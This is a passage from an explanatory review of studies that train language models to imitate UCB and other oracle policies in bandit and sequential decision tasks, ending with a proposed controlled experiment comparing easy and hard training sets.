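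A suffix failure also doesn't prove that an agent has abandoned an arm for good. Suppose UCB, with a bonus weight of 0.5, has tried the best arm once and got a result 1.5 below the average of the arm it now prefers. If we ignore the preferred arm's small bonus, UCB returns to the best arm once 0.5 × √log(t) exceeds 1.5, which takes about 8,100 rounds. In a 300-round test, this run would count as a suffix failure.

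### The rule behind the choices

The larger model's written reasoning gives stronger evidence of a change in the rule. When Chen and colleagues rewarded it for matching UCB on problems with bell-curve rewards, it settled on a slightly different formula, which it mentioned in 98% of its explanations:

score = observed average + C × √(log(N + 1) / N)

This formula has log(N + 1) where UCB has log(t), so the bonus for an idle arm stays fixed until the model tries the arm again. In the example above, UCB returns to the best arm after about 8,100 rounds. With the learned formula and a C of 0.5, the bonus after one try stays at 0.42, so the model doesn't return unless its preferred arm starts doing much worse.

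The correct formula had appeared early in training, but the model often got the square roots and logarithms wrong. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model learned to avoid the formula because these arithmetic errors led to bad results. UCB's choices probably added to the problem, because late in a run they are nearly all greedy. Rewarding the model for matching them is then almost the same as rewarding it for picking the arm with the best average.

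The final model still made mistakes. In one printed example, it calculates a bonus of 0.040 for an arm with 60 tries, where its own formula gives 0.26. That arm's average is 1.11 and every other arm's average is below −1.1, so UCB, the greedy rule and the mistaken calculation all lead to the same choice, and checking only the choice would not reveal the error.

Overall agreement with UCB is a poor test of whether a model learned the rule. Both imitating models matched UCB in more than 80% of the first 50 rounds on familiar problems. But UCB picks the arm with the best average in 83% of those rounds, so a purely greedy model, which always picks that arm, could match it about as often when given the same histories. A better test is to measure agreement only in rounds where UCB picks a different arm.

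Chen and colleagues found that supervised training on answers that showed UCB's calculation taught models to carry it out, at least with familiar kinds of reward. A model rewarded only for the right choice learned a greedier rule that usually agreed with UCB. These results support a weaker claim than the one Nie and colleagues make, which is that a model trained to predict UCB's actions internalises its exploration strategy.

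The models from Nie and colleagues resemble the second case in that their training answers contained only the name of an arm. But their loss function, unlike a reward of 0 or 1, heavily penalises a model that is confident in the greedy arm when UCB explores. Their models may therefore have learned more about the exceptions, though only behavioural measures could confirm this.

### Transfer to noisier problems

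Writing out the calculation didn't make the model apply the rule reliably to every kind of reward. Chen and colleagues trained their supervised model on rewards of 0 and 1, then tested it on one type of problem with bell-curve rewards. In that test, 78% of the time, it chose an arm other than the one it had scored highest. Raising the average reward by 1, which made negative numbers rarer, reduced this to 44%, and lowering it by 1 increased it to 89%. The model rewarded for matching UCB handled the change of reward type much better.

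The models trained on bell-curve rewards also did poorly when noise made the problem harder. In their training problems, the two best arms differ by about 0.67 on average. By the rough calculation used earlier, an agent needs about 18 tries of each to tell them apart. In the harder problems, every arm's average reward lies between 0 and 1, so the gap between the best two averages about 0.17. The agent then needs about 290 tries of each arm with the same noise, and about 860 if the variance of the noise is three times as large.

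Chen and colleagues attribute the poor results to greedy habits that worked with less noise. Their explanation fits the idea that easy training problems teach a shortcut, but they didn't train a model on the noisier problems for comparison. Those problems may simply be hard for any model of this size.

### Oracle training beyond bandits

In *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making*, Zhang, Aghaei and Saghafian (2026) applied similar training to tasks in which actions can change the situation. In their main task, an agent has an energy level from 0 to 9. It can work, which earns a larger reward at higher levels but may use up energy, or charge, which carries a small penalty. The chance that an action changes the level ranges from 50% to 100% across tasks.

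They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on optimal runs from up to 3,200 such tasks. Before each test, the model also saw two optimal runs of the new task in its prompt. These are the shares of the best possible reward that each agent lost:

| Length of task | 5 rounds | 10 rounds | 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 57.6% | 49.6% | 46.4% |
| Untrained, with demonstrations | 15.9% | 31.1% | 43.2% |
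| Fine-tuned, with demonstrations | 3% | 15% | 15% |

Zhang and colleagues varied difficulty by changing the length of the task and the accuracy of the agent's energy readings. When the readings were right 100%, 80% and 50% of the time, the fine-tuned models lost about 9%, 10% and 16% of the reward. But each model's main test used the same conditions as its training, so the results show that noisy tasks are harder, not which training set is better.

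Zhang and colleagues also tested some models under new conditions. A model trained with 80% accurate readings lost only about 10% when the accuracy fell to 60% or 70%. A model trained on the usual range of energy changes lost 7% or less when changes became rarer, though they note that those tasks may be easier. They never compared a model trained on easy tasks with one trained on hard tasks on the same test.

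The results also measure only reward, which doesn't show whether the model learned the rule or a shortcut. In the last two rounds of the energy task, without discounting, the chance of an energy change affects the best action only when the level is 1. A model could therefore do well with nearly the same policy in every task. But when random runs replaced the optimal ones in the prompt, the loss on five-round tasks rose from about 3% to 20%, so the model clearly relied on the demonstrations.

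In another task, the agent had to reach a hidden goal in a grid. The fine-tuned model earned about 95% of the oracle's reward on goals that weren't in its training data. But the prompt contained the oracle's runs to the same goal. The model may have inferred the goal from these runs or just copied their moves, and neither would require it to explore.

### A controlled comparison of easy and hard training sets

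None of these studies separates the difficulty of the training problems from the other differences between the original easy and hard sets. A controlled experiment could do so with eight training sets, one for each combination of gap (0.5 or 0.2), number of arms (5 or 20) and items (videos or clothes). Each set would contain 50 UCB runs of 1,000 rounds, or 50,000 decisions.

All the sets should use raw history and the same training settings. Averaging the loss over the words in each name would keep the longer clothing names from having more weight in training.

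Three more sets would answer related questions:

- A mixed set has six or seven runs of each of the eight kinds, 50 in total.
- A copy of the original easy set has 50 runs of 300 rounds, or 15,000 decisions.
- A larger version of the original easy set has 167 runs of 300 rounds, or about 50,000 decisions. Comparing it with the copy shows the effect of more data, and comparing it with the 1,000-round easy set shows the effect of longer runs.

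Every model should play all eight kinds of problem for 1,000 rounds, with new item names and rewards. Two extra problems can show whether a model is just looking for an arm with an average above 0.5. In one, the best arm gives a reward 40% of the time and the others 20%, so no arm meets that threshold. In the other, the rates are 80% and 60%, so every arm meets it and such a model tends to settle on the first one it tries. Both problems need a narrow gap, because with a gap of 0.5 the best arm must average at least 0.5 and the others at most 0.5.

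The researcher should report regret, best-arm share, least-tried share and suffix failures separately for each kind of problem. She can also show the models histories in which the candidate rules disagree, such as this one after 40 rounds, with a bonus weight of 1:

| Arm | Tries | Average | UCB score | Rule that picks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0.60 | 1.03 | Repeat the winner |
| B | 6 | 0.50 | 1.28 | UCB |
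| C | 4 | 0.00 | 0.96 | Pick the arm tried least |
| D | 5 | 0.20 | 1.06 | None |
| E | 5 | 0.20 | 1.06 | None |

One such choice is weak evidence, but a few hundred would show which rule a model follows most closely. Some of the histories shown to the model should come from UCB's runs and some from the model's own, because Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that single-round choices depend heavily on how the history was generated.

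The experiment needs many test runs because suffix failures can be rare. Telling a 5% failure rate from a 10% one takes about 430 runs in each group. Training three models on each set and testing each model 40 times per problem gives 480 runs each for wide-gap and narrow-gap training. Runs from the same model aren't fully independent, so the real precision would be somewhat lower. Based on the costs Nie and colleagues report, 30 test runs of Flash on one problem cost about $31 at early-2025 prices. Testing all 33 models on the ten kinds of problem would cost roughly $14,000, plus fine-tuning.

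#### Results that would support each explanation

If easy data teaches a shortcut, the easy-trained model should do about as well as any other on easy problems but abandon the best arm more often on hard ones. In the test histories, it should choose arm A. Its disadvantage should depend on how often "repeat the winner" agrees with UCB in training. In the noise-free calculation, agreement ranged from 17% of decisions with 20 arms and a narrow gap to 92% with five arms and a wide gap. Real UCB runs will give somewhat different figures, so the researcher would need to measure agreement in her own data.

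The most useful comparison is between five arms with a narrow gap (69% agreement) and 20 arms with a wide gap (64%), because these sets offer almost the same shortcut but differ in both gap and number of arms. If the shortcut explanation is right, models trained on the two sets should explore about equally well on the hardest problems. If similarity to the test matters more, the model trained with 20 arms should do better on other 20-armed problems, the model trained with a narrow gap should do better on other narrow gaps, and training on videos should help most with videos.

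If the hard-trained model does better on hard problems because they resemble its training examples, it should also do worse than the easy-trained model on easy problems, by roughly as much. The share of its choices that go to the least-tried arm would help explain such a result. If it kept returning to poor arms long after UCB had stopped, it may have learned a shortcut from the hard set, which is to pick whichever arm has been tried least.

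If the original result came mainly from the amount of data, the eight equal sets should produce models of similar quality, and the model trained on 15,000 easy decisions should do worse than the one trained on 50,000, even on new problems of the same kind. If models instead improve only on longer test runs, and only after training on 1,000-round histories, that would suggest run length was responsible.

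The mixed set is less useful for choosing between these explanations, because its variety and its similarity to the tests could both help the model. It is more useful for deciding what to train on in practice. If the mixed-trained model does as well as each specialised model on the kind of problem that model was trained on, a developer whose oracle needs as little compute as UCB has little reason to choose a single level of difficulty.
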